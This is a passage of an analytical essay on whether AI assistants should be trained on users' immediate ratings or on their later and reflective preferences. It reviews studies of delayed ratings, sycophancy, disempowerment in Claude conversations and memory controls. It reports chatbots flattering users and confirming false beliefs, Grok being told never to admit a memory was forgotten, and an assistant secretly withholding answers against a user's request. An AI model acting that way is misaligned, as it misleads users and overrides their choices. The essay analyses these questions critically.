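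Adding notes at random would be hard to justify for political opinions or companionship, where an unwanted change could do real damage. Researchers could instead take something away, as Nyhan and colleagues did, by deleting the relevant notes for a randomly chosen half of the people who already had them.

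## Does approval in the moment match later judgement?

Assistants mostly learn from immediate reactions. If the student's thumbs-up in October predicts what she will think of the same reply after the exam, a developer can train on that thumbs-up without harm, and the case against relying on users' momentary wants is much weaker.

Training makes an assistant favour replies that score higher than the alternatives, so a person's scores can change later without making the original ratings misleading, as long as the replies keep the same ranking. Suppose the student gives a bare answer 5 out of 5 on Sunday and a hint 3. If she lowers both scores by a point in January, the answer still scores higher, and the Sunday ratings trained the assistant to favour the right reply. If she instead gives the answer 3 and the hint 4 in January, the Sunday ratings trained it to favour the wrong one.

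Even partial agreement could be enough. In a simple statistical model where people's immediate and later ratings of replies to the same question have a correlation of ρ, choosing replies by their immediate ratings gives

later gain = ρ × immediate gain

with both gains in standard deviations. Picking the best of 32 replies by immediate rating raises that rating by about two standard deviations on average. With ρ at 0.5, the later rating still rises by about one. In this model, immediate feedback does harm only where ρ is negative, which means that people come to regret the very features that pleased them at first. That might be true of flattery and false of clear writing, so an average over all replies could hide it.

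### Rating the same reply two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, describe BITE, a browser extension that collects both judgements. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as homework, shopping or travel, a pop-up asks her to rate the conversation on five-point scales. The extension then checks the emails she opens in Gmail. If one concerns the same topic, it calculates

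overlap = words in both texts / words in either text

When the overlap is above 0.5, the extension shows the user the old conversation and asks whether she would now rate it differently. For example, a booking confirmation could lead the extension to ask about earlier travel advice.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants reconsidered 71 of the conversations after a related email, on average 44 hours later.

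| Rating | Times raised | Times lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five ratings became less favourable on average, but only the change in trust passes the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and only just. If the five tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed by luck.

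A study of eight people can show very little, even if each person gives many ratings. Twenty-nine drops in clarity and no rises would be overwhelming evidence if they came from 29 people. The researchers probably compared an average for each person, because this kind of test gives a p-value of 0.068 when there are only four changes, all in the same direction. Even if seven of the eight people had come to trust the replies less, a simple count of people would not have been statistically significant.

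The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations again without a related email. If most first ratings were near the top of the scale, careless second ratings would tend to be lower. The questions may also have had an effect, since one participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the assistant affirmed her.

The interviews are more useful than the statistics because they show what changed people's minds. One participant relied on ChatGPT for information about a workplace policy and confidently emailed colleagues about it, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both learned something about the reply they had received, but neither said they now wanted a different kind of reply.

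Two days would be long enough for the student to discover a wrong formula, but not to find out how a term of bare answers had affected her understanding. BITE also collected ratings of only one reply to each request, so it can't show whether a different reply would have been rated higher later. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues did find such a difference between its two assistants, which scored almost the same until buyers learned what they had bought.

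### Approval of risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by an Anthropic researcher, looked for conversations in which Claude might draw people away from their own values. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Values here are guiding principles that hold across situations, so they are closer to reflective preferences than to momentary wants.

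A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential, as when Claude confirms a dubious belief.
- Value judgement distortion potential, as when a user asks Claude for moral verdicts and accepts them.
- Action distortion potential, as when Claude writes every message in someone's courtship.

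Disempowerment counted as actualized only when the transcript contained signs that it had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

The main sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible risk, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The most common severe rating was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were each rated severe in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

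The researchers checked whether users approved of such conversations by examining more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues interpret this cautiously. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less risky reply. People who give a thumbs up or down may also differ from those who don't. The researchers suggest that short-term preferences may conflict with people's long-term interests, but also that people may have a robust wish to defer. A high rating for a risky conversation is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who gets good help with a difficult message has reason to be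 pleased, and may still be pleased a year later.

### What the transcripts show about regret

The study gives examples of regret but does not establish how common it is. In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached. Many regretted it immediately. The summaries illustrate this with phrases such as "it wasn't me", which are not users' exact words.

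Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048%. Another group of about 50 cases included people who had ended relationships or lost money because of such beliefs. Most of them still held the beliefs, so asking them to reconsider their ratings would probably not have exposed the problem.

The thumbs ratings fit this difference. Users rated conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs above average, and those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements well below it. The second result is partly circular, because the classifier used regret as one sign of these cases. It shows that people who express regret also give low ratings, but not that people who approve of a risky conversation usually regret it later.

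The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time. A user who regretted a message the following week would appear in the figures only if she returned to the same chat and said so. They therefore think their rates of actualized disempowerment are probably lower bounds.

The student's request for an answer would probably not count as risky. The rating scheme treats help with low-stakes or technical tasks as harmless, and the researchers don't consider losing a skill disempowering in itself. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The student's lost practice would matter under their definition if it kept her from acting on her values, for instance because she cared about understanding statistics. A transcript of her request alone wouldn't show that.

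Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether training would reinforce risky replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model neither amplified nor corrected the tendency in the thumbs ratings. The grader that classified the replies was noisy, and the prompts were not typical of real use.

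### Flattering replies and apologies

Thumbs ratings can't show how people would have reacted to a different reply, but an experiment with random assignment can. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved.

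Afterwards, on seven-point scales, people who had used the endorsing chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. The effects on people's judgements were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Their sense of being right rose by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1.34 and 1.04.

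Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor telling participants that a human had written it significantly affected their judgements of the conflict. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, so many of them probably didn't discount its approval as flattery.

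This is strong evidence that people give higher immediate ratings to replies that make them less willing to apologize. But Cheng and colleagues measured everything straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone later disapproved of the flattering replies. The researchers set the standard by which these replies counted as harmful. That standard had some independent support in the imagined conflicts, which were adapted from forum posts whose writers the community had blamed. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and a participant who had behaved well had less reason to apologize.

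Part of the difference could also come from the other chatbot, which disapproved of what people had done and may have made some of them too ready to blame themselves. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

If the student asked about the study session she had skipped, she would probably give a higher rating that evening to an assistant that excused her. She might think differently after her classmates stopped rearranging sessions for her. To find out how often people change their minds like this, the researchers would have had to ask participants some weeks later whether they were glad they had apologized, or glad they hadn't.

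### Training memory on what users prefer

Developers could also use immediate ratings to train an assistant when to draw on its memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents a model for this purpose, based on the judgements of 87 ChatGPT users. Each participant extracted a profile and 100 recent requests from their ChatGPT account, and added recent events from their life. For each selected request, one of three current models wrote one reply using nine retrieved memories and another using none. Participants then chose the reply they would rather receive.

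Users often prefer a reply written without the assistant's memories of them. With an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, people preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. With an instruction to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

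The reward model compares the two replies on about a dozen features, x₁, x₂ and so on, and predicts the probability p that the user will prefer the one with memory:

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights w, learned from users' choices, set how much each feature counts, and b is a constant. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices it had not been trained on. Always choosing the reply without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 as a judge was right 58.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 and a standard reward model also favoured replies with memory much more often than users did. Training on users' own choices could therefore make an assistant less likely to mention a user's divorce when answering a question about scheduling.

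The model would probably not close the gap between immediate and later judgement, because it was trained on choices people made while reading. Its largest weights were for more headings (0.65) and greater length (0.57), which a reader can see at a glance. The relevance of the memories came third (0.39). The model also scores one reply at a time, so it can't account for the effect of receiving the same kind of reply for months. If the student preferred the bare answer in each of twenty comparisons, the training data would not show how those answers affected her exam.

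Participants' choices may partly reflect later judgement, because the requests came from their past conversations and some people may already have known how things had turned out. For example, someone choosing between two pieces of advice about a job interview could already have had the interview. But the instructions asked which reply participants would prefer to receive, and the researchers didn't record what participants knew about the outcome.

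Ten participants repeated some of their choices three days later without seeing their earlier ones. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, or 74% when their first preference had been strong. The researchers trained the model only on strong preferences because these were more consistent, but a strong first impression can still be wrong. The retest also helps in interpreting BITE's results, because participants changed many of their judgements within days even though nobody had timed the questions around a related event. The researchers acknowledge that three days is too short to reveal longer-term changes, and they have not yet used the model to train an assistant.

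### When the later judgement is wrong

A defender of immediate feedback can reply that later judgements are also flawed. People who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. If the student falls ill on exam day and fails, she may blame the short answers, although they had little to do with it. If the exam is easy, she may give them too much credit. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no independent measure of outcomes, and they accept that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias or changed expectations.

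Later ratings may also differ because circumstances have changed. One BITE participant found an AI-generated travel itinerary useful for narrowing down his options but less dependable for hotel prices. Lowering the rating corrects a mistake if a price was wrong when the assistant gave it, but is weak evidence about the reply's quality if the price was right and rose the next day. A follow-up could distinguish these cases by asking users what changed their minds and whether it was already true when they got the reply.

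This test works better for facts than for wants. Suppose the student decides in January to become a researcher and wishes she had worked from hints. Her October ratings weren't based on a false belief, and her new plans don't show that she wanted something different at the time. The assistant may also have influenced the later judgement, as Claude apparently did with the users who still held the false beliefs it had confirmed.

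These objections mean that a later rating isn't automatically correct, but it can still be informative. If researchers randomly assign hints or answers to enough people, bad luck should affect both groups about equally, and so should a general tendency to become more critical with time. If people's opinion of answers still falls further than their opinion of hints, neither luck nor that tendency can explain the difference.

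### The data that would settle it

Researchers would need to follow a random sample of conversations, not only those that users chose to rate or that resembled an email. When a request left room for either a hint or an answer, the assistant would pick one at random. The user would rate it immediately, then again after two days, a month and the end of term. Several follow-ups are necessary because opinions can go on changing, as they did when the warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their lead over four weeks. The result of interest would be

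difference = change in ratings of answers − change in ratings of hints

If this stayed close to zero, people would not have changed how they ranked the two kinds of reply over time. If it was negative and large enough to reverse the ranking, training on immediate ratings would have favoured replies that people later ranked lower. Researchers could make the same comparison between replies that excuse the user and replies that challenge her, or between replies with and without memory.

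Assuming that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, a study would need about 565 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. A company that already asks for thumbs-up ratings could easily recruit that many. Storage is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited period, so participants would have to agree to longer retention. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used thumbs ratings to study trends because of this limit.

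At each follow-up, users would see the original conversation but not their earlier rating. A random half would rate it before being reminded of what had happened since, and the rest would rate it afterwards. Comparing the two groups would help separate ordinary inconsistency from the effect of knowing the outcome. All users would also say what, if anything, had changed their minds. Researchers could then train the model from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* twice, once on immediate choices and once on later ones. If headings lost most of their weight in the second version, they had appealed to users mainly at first.

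Ratings alone would not be enough, because people can be wrong both in the moment and later. The researchers would also test the student's statistics without the assistant. If she approved of the bare answers in both October and January but couldn't do the problems herself, her consistent approval would not show that the answers had helped her learn.

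## Who decides when a stated wish and a reflective preference conflict?

In October, the student made a rule that the assistant should start with a hint. In November, while working on a topic that will be in the exam, she types that she just wants the answer. Her problem set isn't due for five days, so she isn't short of time. Test scores and later ratings might show which reply would help her more, but they can't show whether the assistant may override her request.

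*Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes two ways an assistant can go wrong. It may reinforce users' blind spots by deferring to them, or ignore how they differ by pursuing its own objectives. Defenders of reflective preferences hope to avoid both by having the assistant pursue an aim that comes from the user herself, but critics doubt that the assistant would be pursuing such an aim.

### Preferences that the question creates

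In an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990, some students were given a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this doesn't show whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' too low.

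They also describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The student's October dialogue may have had the opposite bias. It took place on a free Saturday, when she could hardly imagine how tired she would be on a weekday evening, and the assistant had just asked her about the exam. Her rule may record only what she wanted that Saturday, and be no closer to her real preference than what she types on Wednesday.

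In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) answers a similar objection to nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing options. He and Richard Thaler had proposed that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein thinks this test works well for a man with heart disease who wants to take his medicine, forgets, and is glad of a text message, and for a student who drinks more than she would like and welcomes help in cutting down. It works less well for a woman whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan. She is content with it but would have been just as content with an expensive one, so the employer can't use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein concedes that such approval may not be entirely comforting, recalling that the hero of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ends up loving Big Brother. In these cases, he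 suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

If the student already wanted to pass the exam without help, a hint on Wednesday serves a goal she had before the dialogue. But she decided to return to exam topics later in the week only because the assistant raised the exam. If it had asked about her sleep instead, she might have ended the dialogue with a different rule and liked it just as much.

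Sugden (2017) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves", and that their case would be less persuasive if they kept to one. Defenders of reflective preferences could make the same mistake by citing a user's earlier goals to justify a rule and her later contentment to show that it worked.

Asking the same question in different circumstances would help. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, who separate the options in a choice from circumstances f that shouldn't matter, such as where the cake stands on a cafeteria counter. In its simplest form, their rule is

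x ranks above y only if the person chooses x over y under every f

Suppose the assistant asks the student twice on a Saturday and twice on a weekday evening whether she wants hints or answers, mentioning the exam once each day. If she wants hints for practice exam questions all four times, the assistant can store that preference with some confidence. If she wants hints for problem sets on Saturday but answers on the weekday evening, the rule doesn't rank either preference above the other.

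Unfortunately, conflicts arise mostly where people's answers vary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices people made when their attention or reasoning was impaired. Someone would then have to decide whether the student's tiredness on Wednesday distorts her judgement or is a good reason to stop working.

### The inner rational agent

Economists who try to correct for such effects often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences, and that no psychological theory explains how such an agent would reason.

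In one thought experiment, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, so he knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Without a formula for converting health into enjoyment, he may still be unable to say which is better overall. He could then take whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. Removing every error from Joe's thinking might therefore not reveal a preference between cake and fruit.

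Similarly, with perfect information the student could learn how many marks an evening of hints would add, but not how much those marks are worth to her compared with an evening with her friends. She may still have to form a view on that.

The argument doesn't cover plain errors. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for the same energy has probably made a mistake. Likewise, if the student asks for answers because she wrongly believes reading solutions prepares her as well as solving problems does, the assistant can correct her without a theory of her true self.

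Defenders of reflective preferences can also rely on what the user has said, without assuming an inner agent. The student says that she wants to pass without help and that this takes practice, but she is now avoiding practice. An assistant can notice this conflict, but she could resolve it either by accepting the hint or by giving up the goal. The assistant is therefore justified in asking her about it, but not in deciding for her.

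In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) now agrees with Infante and colleagues that Thaler and Sunstein's argument relies on an inner agent. He justifies nudges by rules of thumb about what is usually good for people, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse. He thinks these rules are a questionable basis for coercion but good enough for weak steering that people can easily refuse. By that standard, an assistant could default to hints before an exam, because practice usually helps, and give the answer to anyone who asks.

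This is a sensible default for users with no settled preference, but it is no longer an account of what the individual user wants. Hausman also assumes that whoever sets the default has the authority to promote people's welfare, but acknowledges that this is disputable. A company that sells subscriptions has a weaker claim to that authority than an elected government.

### Borrowed and harsh ideals

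A second-order desire, in Frankfurt's sense, may not be a person's own either. Hausman imagines a friend, Mary, who is nearly diabetic. She eats two helpings of mousse at dinner and regrets it the next day. Mary identifies with the part of her that wants to diet, but Hausman points out that she could be wrong and might really be an epicure who hasn't shaken off an ascetic upbringing. Her regret shows that she disapproves of what she did, but not where the disapproval comes from.

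The student may want to pass without help because her father thinks that getting help is cheating. An assistant that protected this wish would enforce her father's standard every evening. Considered ideals can also be too severe. She might calmly endorse a timetable that leaves her five hours of sleep, and she would be wiser to follow a momentary wish to abandon it than to keep to it.

Most ideals come from other people, though, and a person can make one her own by examining it. *Why This and Not That?* proposes that the assistant ask users for the reasons behind patterns in their own reflection, which it can't infer. If the student types that her father would be ashamed of her, she may notice that she doesn't share his view. But she may also endorse one borrowed ideal because of another, so asking gives her a chance to reject the ideal but can't guarantee that the result is authentic. Hausman's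 rules of thumb also help, since people's need for sleep counts against a punishing timetable as much as against a late night of videos.

### Who guides the reflection

An assistant that leads such a dialogue chooses the examples and suggests what might matter. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* acknowledges that legitimate preference change is hard to distinguish in practice from undue influence by an AI system or a third party. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether an assistant should preserve a user's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate. It mentions the suggestion that an assistant ask permission before proposing new behaviour. Asking permission protects users from surprises, but users who agree to hear suggestions can't know in advance how those suggestions will affect them.

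An assistant's developer has its own interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies to developers the duty of loyalty that trustees owe to the people they act for. Under this standard, a conflict of interest is a breach even if it harms nobody. A developer has such a conflict when it controls the features that affect users, it gains from their engagement, and that engagement diverges from their welfare. Correcting one bad behaviour in the model may improve its replies, but the developer still has the same conflict when it makes its next decision.

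Suppose a company finds that students who commit to a long-term study goal keep their subscriptions longer. Its assistant could encourage such commitments and mention them whenever a student thinks of cancelling. She would find it harder to argue with an assistant that claimed to speak for her better self than to correct one that misread a passing request. Advertising adds another motive. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising trial passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks.

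Even if an assistant never asks about people's goals, the company still influences users by choosing the assistant's default. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* finds no conflict in optimizing for feedback that tracks the user's benefit, and a test the student takes without the assistant would come close to providing such feedback. The company could store her goals in her own words, along with the questions that led to them, and forbid the assistant to cite them when it sells her something. Outside auditors could then check whether users' "considered" goals tended to be profitable for the company.

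### Four replies on a Wednesday evening

The assistant could give the student the answer. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that an assistant should follow a permissible present instruction even when it departs from an earlier profile, without requiring the user to correct the profile first. The student loses one evening's practice, which she can make up before Monday. But if she asks every evening and always gets the answer, her October rule has no effect.

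It could also give her the answer, remind her that she wanted to practise exam topics, and offer a similar problem. How she takes the reminder probably depends on whether she wrote the goal herself. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI prompts that helped people reflect on their goals during meetings, 8 of 12 participants wanted some control, such as entering the goals themselves or correcting the AI's errors. One didn't object to the AI's questions but wanted to know why it was asking them. How often the assistant reminds her also matters. Del Rosario's chatbot was right that he wanted to lose weight, but it annoyed him by mentioning this when he was looking for restaurants on a trip.

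Under the October rule, the assistant would start with a hint. Both the rule and the request are the student's own words, so the principle of following her stated preferences doesn't settle the matter until someone ranks them. Normally the later instruction wins. An earlier one can take priority if it covers how to treat later ones, as when Ulysses told his crew to keep him tied to the mast whatever he ordered once he heard the Sirens. The student's rule doesn't cover what to do when she objects. A better version would be: "Start with one hint, even if I ask for the answer. If I ask again, give it to me." The assistant would then respond to her Wednesday request with a hint, as she had planned, and she could get the answer by typing one more line.

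The assistant could also withhold the answer no matter how often she asked. Infante and colleagues compare nudging with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child's desire for chocolate is real and not mistaken, but the parent overrules it for the sake of the child's diet. A company has no such authority over an adult student, who could also paste the problem into another chatbot. Withholding the answer secretly, such as by giving a deliberately vague reply, would be worse. *When History Overrides Intent* requires an assistant to disclose any material departure from the user's request and get the user's explicit approval.

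The three views on personalization would judge these replies roughly as follows.

| Reply | Serve stated preferences | Limit profiles | Personalize to reflective preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't become the default | Yes, occasionally |
| Give the answer and mention the goal | Yes, if she wants reminders | Yes, if she wrote the goal and can delete it | Yes |
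| Start with a hint under her rule | Yes, if the rule covers such requests | Yes, if the rule expires | Yes |
| Withhold the answer | Only if she arranged it in advance | Only if she arranged it for a limited time | Some would, but prior consent makes the case much stronger |

Higher stakes justify more interruption. In one experiment in *When History Overrides Intent*, an assistant that asked for consent reduced task completion about as much as one that firmly resisted. The paper therefore recommends reserving such checks for decisions important enough to justify the interruption. One homework problem is not important enough, but the student's last unread practice exam might be, because she can't use it to test herself after seeing the answers. A check also makes sense before an assistant sends an angry message to a former partner, since some Claude users immediately regretted such messages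 and a message can't be taken back once it has been read. In these cases, a single question is compatible with all three views, and the user still decides after answering it.

Prior consent can justify refusing a user's request. A user who wants to stop gambling might tell her assistant not to help her place bets for six months, even if she later asks it to. When it refuses, it is following her earlier instruction, so even someone who thinks only stated preferences count can approve. The instruction should name the activity and have an end date. She should also be able to cancel it, perhaps with a day's delay so that she can't cancel it immediately during a craving.

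### What people find acceptable

People don't agree on when an assistant's influence goes too far. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about chatbot replies that used "dark patterns", a term for designs that mislead or pressure users. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each with two replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and said whether either seemed manipulative and which they preferred. Participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, and in 57 of those (18%) they still preferred the manipulative reply.

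Preferences varied with the kind of manipulation. Only 1 of 31 people who recognized unrequested product recommendations preferred them, compared with 8 of 25 for excessive flattery. One participant said that flattery was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". These figures are approximate because the paper's counts are inconsistent. The paper also reports that only 17 people recognized the flattery and that participants recognized about 7.5 patterns each, which would make roughly 255 cases instead of 310.

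The study therefore counts against a single standard for all users, though its small, young sample can't show how common each attitude is. Accepting a reply in an interview also doesn't mean endorsing it on reflection. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming", but within minutes, after comparing it with a neutral reply that advised talking to a doctor, she felt deceived. Others saw both replies, understood the manipulation and still liked it. An assistant that overruled these users in the name of their reflective preferences couldn't justify doing so by saying they hadn't noticed the manipulation.

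### What memory controls can settle

If people differ, companies could let each user decide what their assistant remembers. The phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory, according to CJR. Hindustan Times reports that the major assistants offer some way to view, edit or delete stored information and let users turn memory off. Google says it also lets people keep personalization on while blocking particular information.

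The student could view her profile, find the old note about direct answers, and replace it with her rule. She could also block the note and keep the rest of the profile in use. If she switched memory off, the assistant would stop using the note, but it would also stop using the rule unless she had put it in her custom instructions.

In 2025 these controls were unreliable. Bogen found that deletion didn't always work, although one reader couldn't reproduce this. Bogen adds that users may need to delete the conversations behind a memory as well as the memory itself. xAI instructed its assistant, Grok, never to confirm that it had changed or forgotten a memory. Joshi found that ChatGPT didn't reliably follow a preference it had saved. When she asked it what it knew about her personal life, the answer didn't fully match the saved memories in her settings, so a user who checks that list may miss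 some of what affects the replies she gets.

Assistants have improved in some ways since then. OpenAI's figures suggest that ChatGPT now follows stored preferences more often, though it still failed more than a quarter of the company's tests in 2026. Google's blocking feature would suit someone like Del Rosario, who wanted his chatbot to know about his divorce without bringing it up. But these are the companies' own claims, and they don't show that deleted information stops affecting replies. OpenAI's newer system may even make deletion harder to verify, because a deleted preference could return in its rewritten summary if the chats remained. A company could test whether deletion works by adding an invented preference to one of two identical accounts and then deleting it. If outsiders could still tell the accounts' replies apart more often than chance, the deletion would have failed.

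Controls also help only the people who use them. Many people don't know about the newer ones or never check their settings, according to Hindustan Times. In the YouTube trial described earlier, the group that had to open a settings page revised its preferences only once in ten days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, has drafted legislation that would instead wipe chatbots' memory between sessions for teenagers. This would protect a teenager from having a profile built on her worst nights, but it would also prevent her from giving the assistant a rule to follow on the next bad night.

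Even reliable controls would not resolve the student's conflict, because she could delete her October rule in seconds on Wednesday evening. If the deletion took effect at once, she would get what she wanted in the moment, while a delay until morning would keep the rule in force for one more night. If she chose between immediate and delayed deletion when she made the rule, the assistant would not have to judge which of her wishes was the real one.
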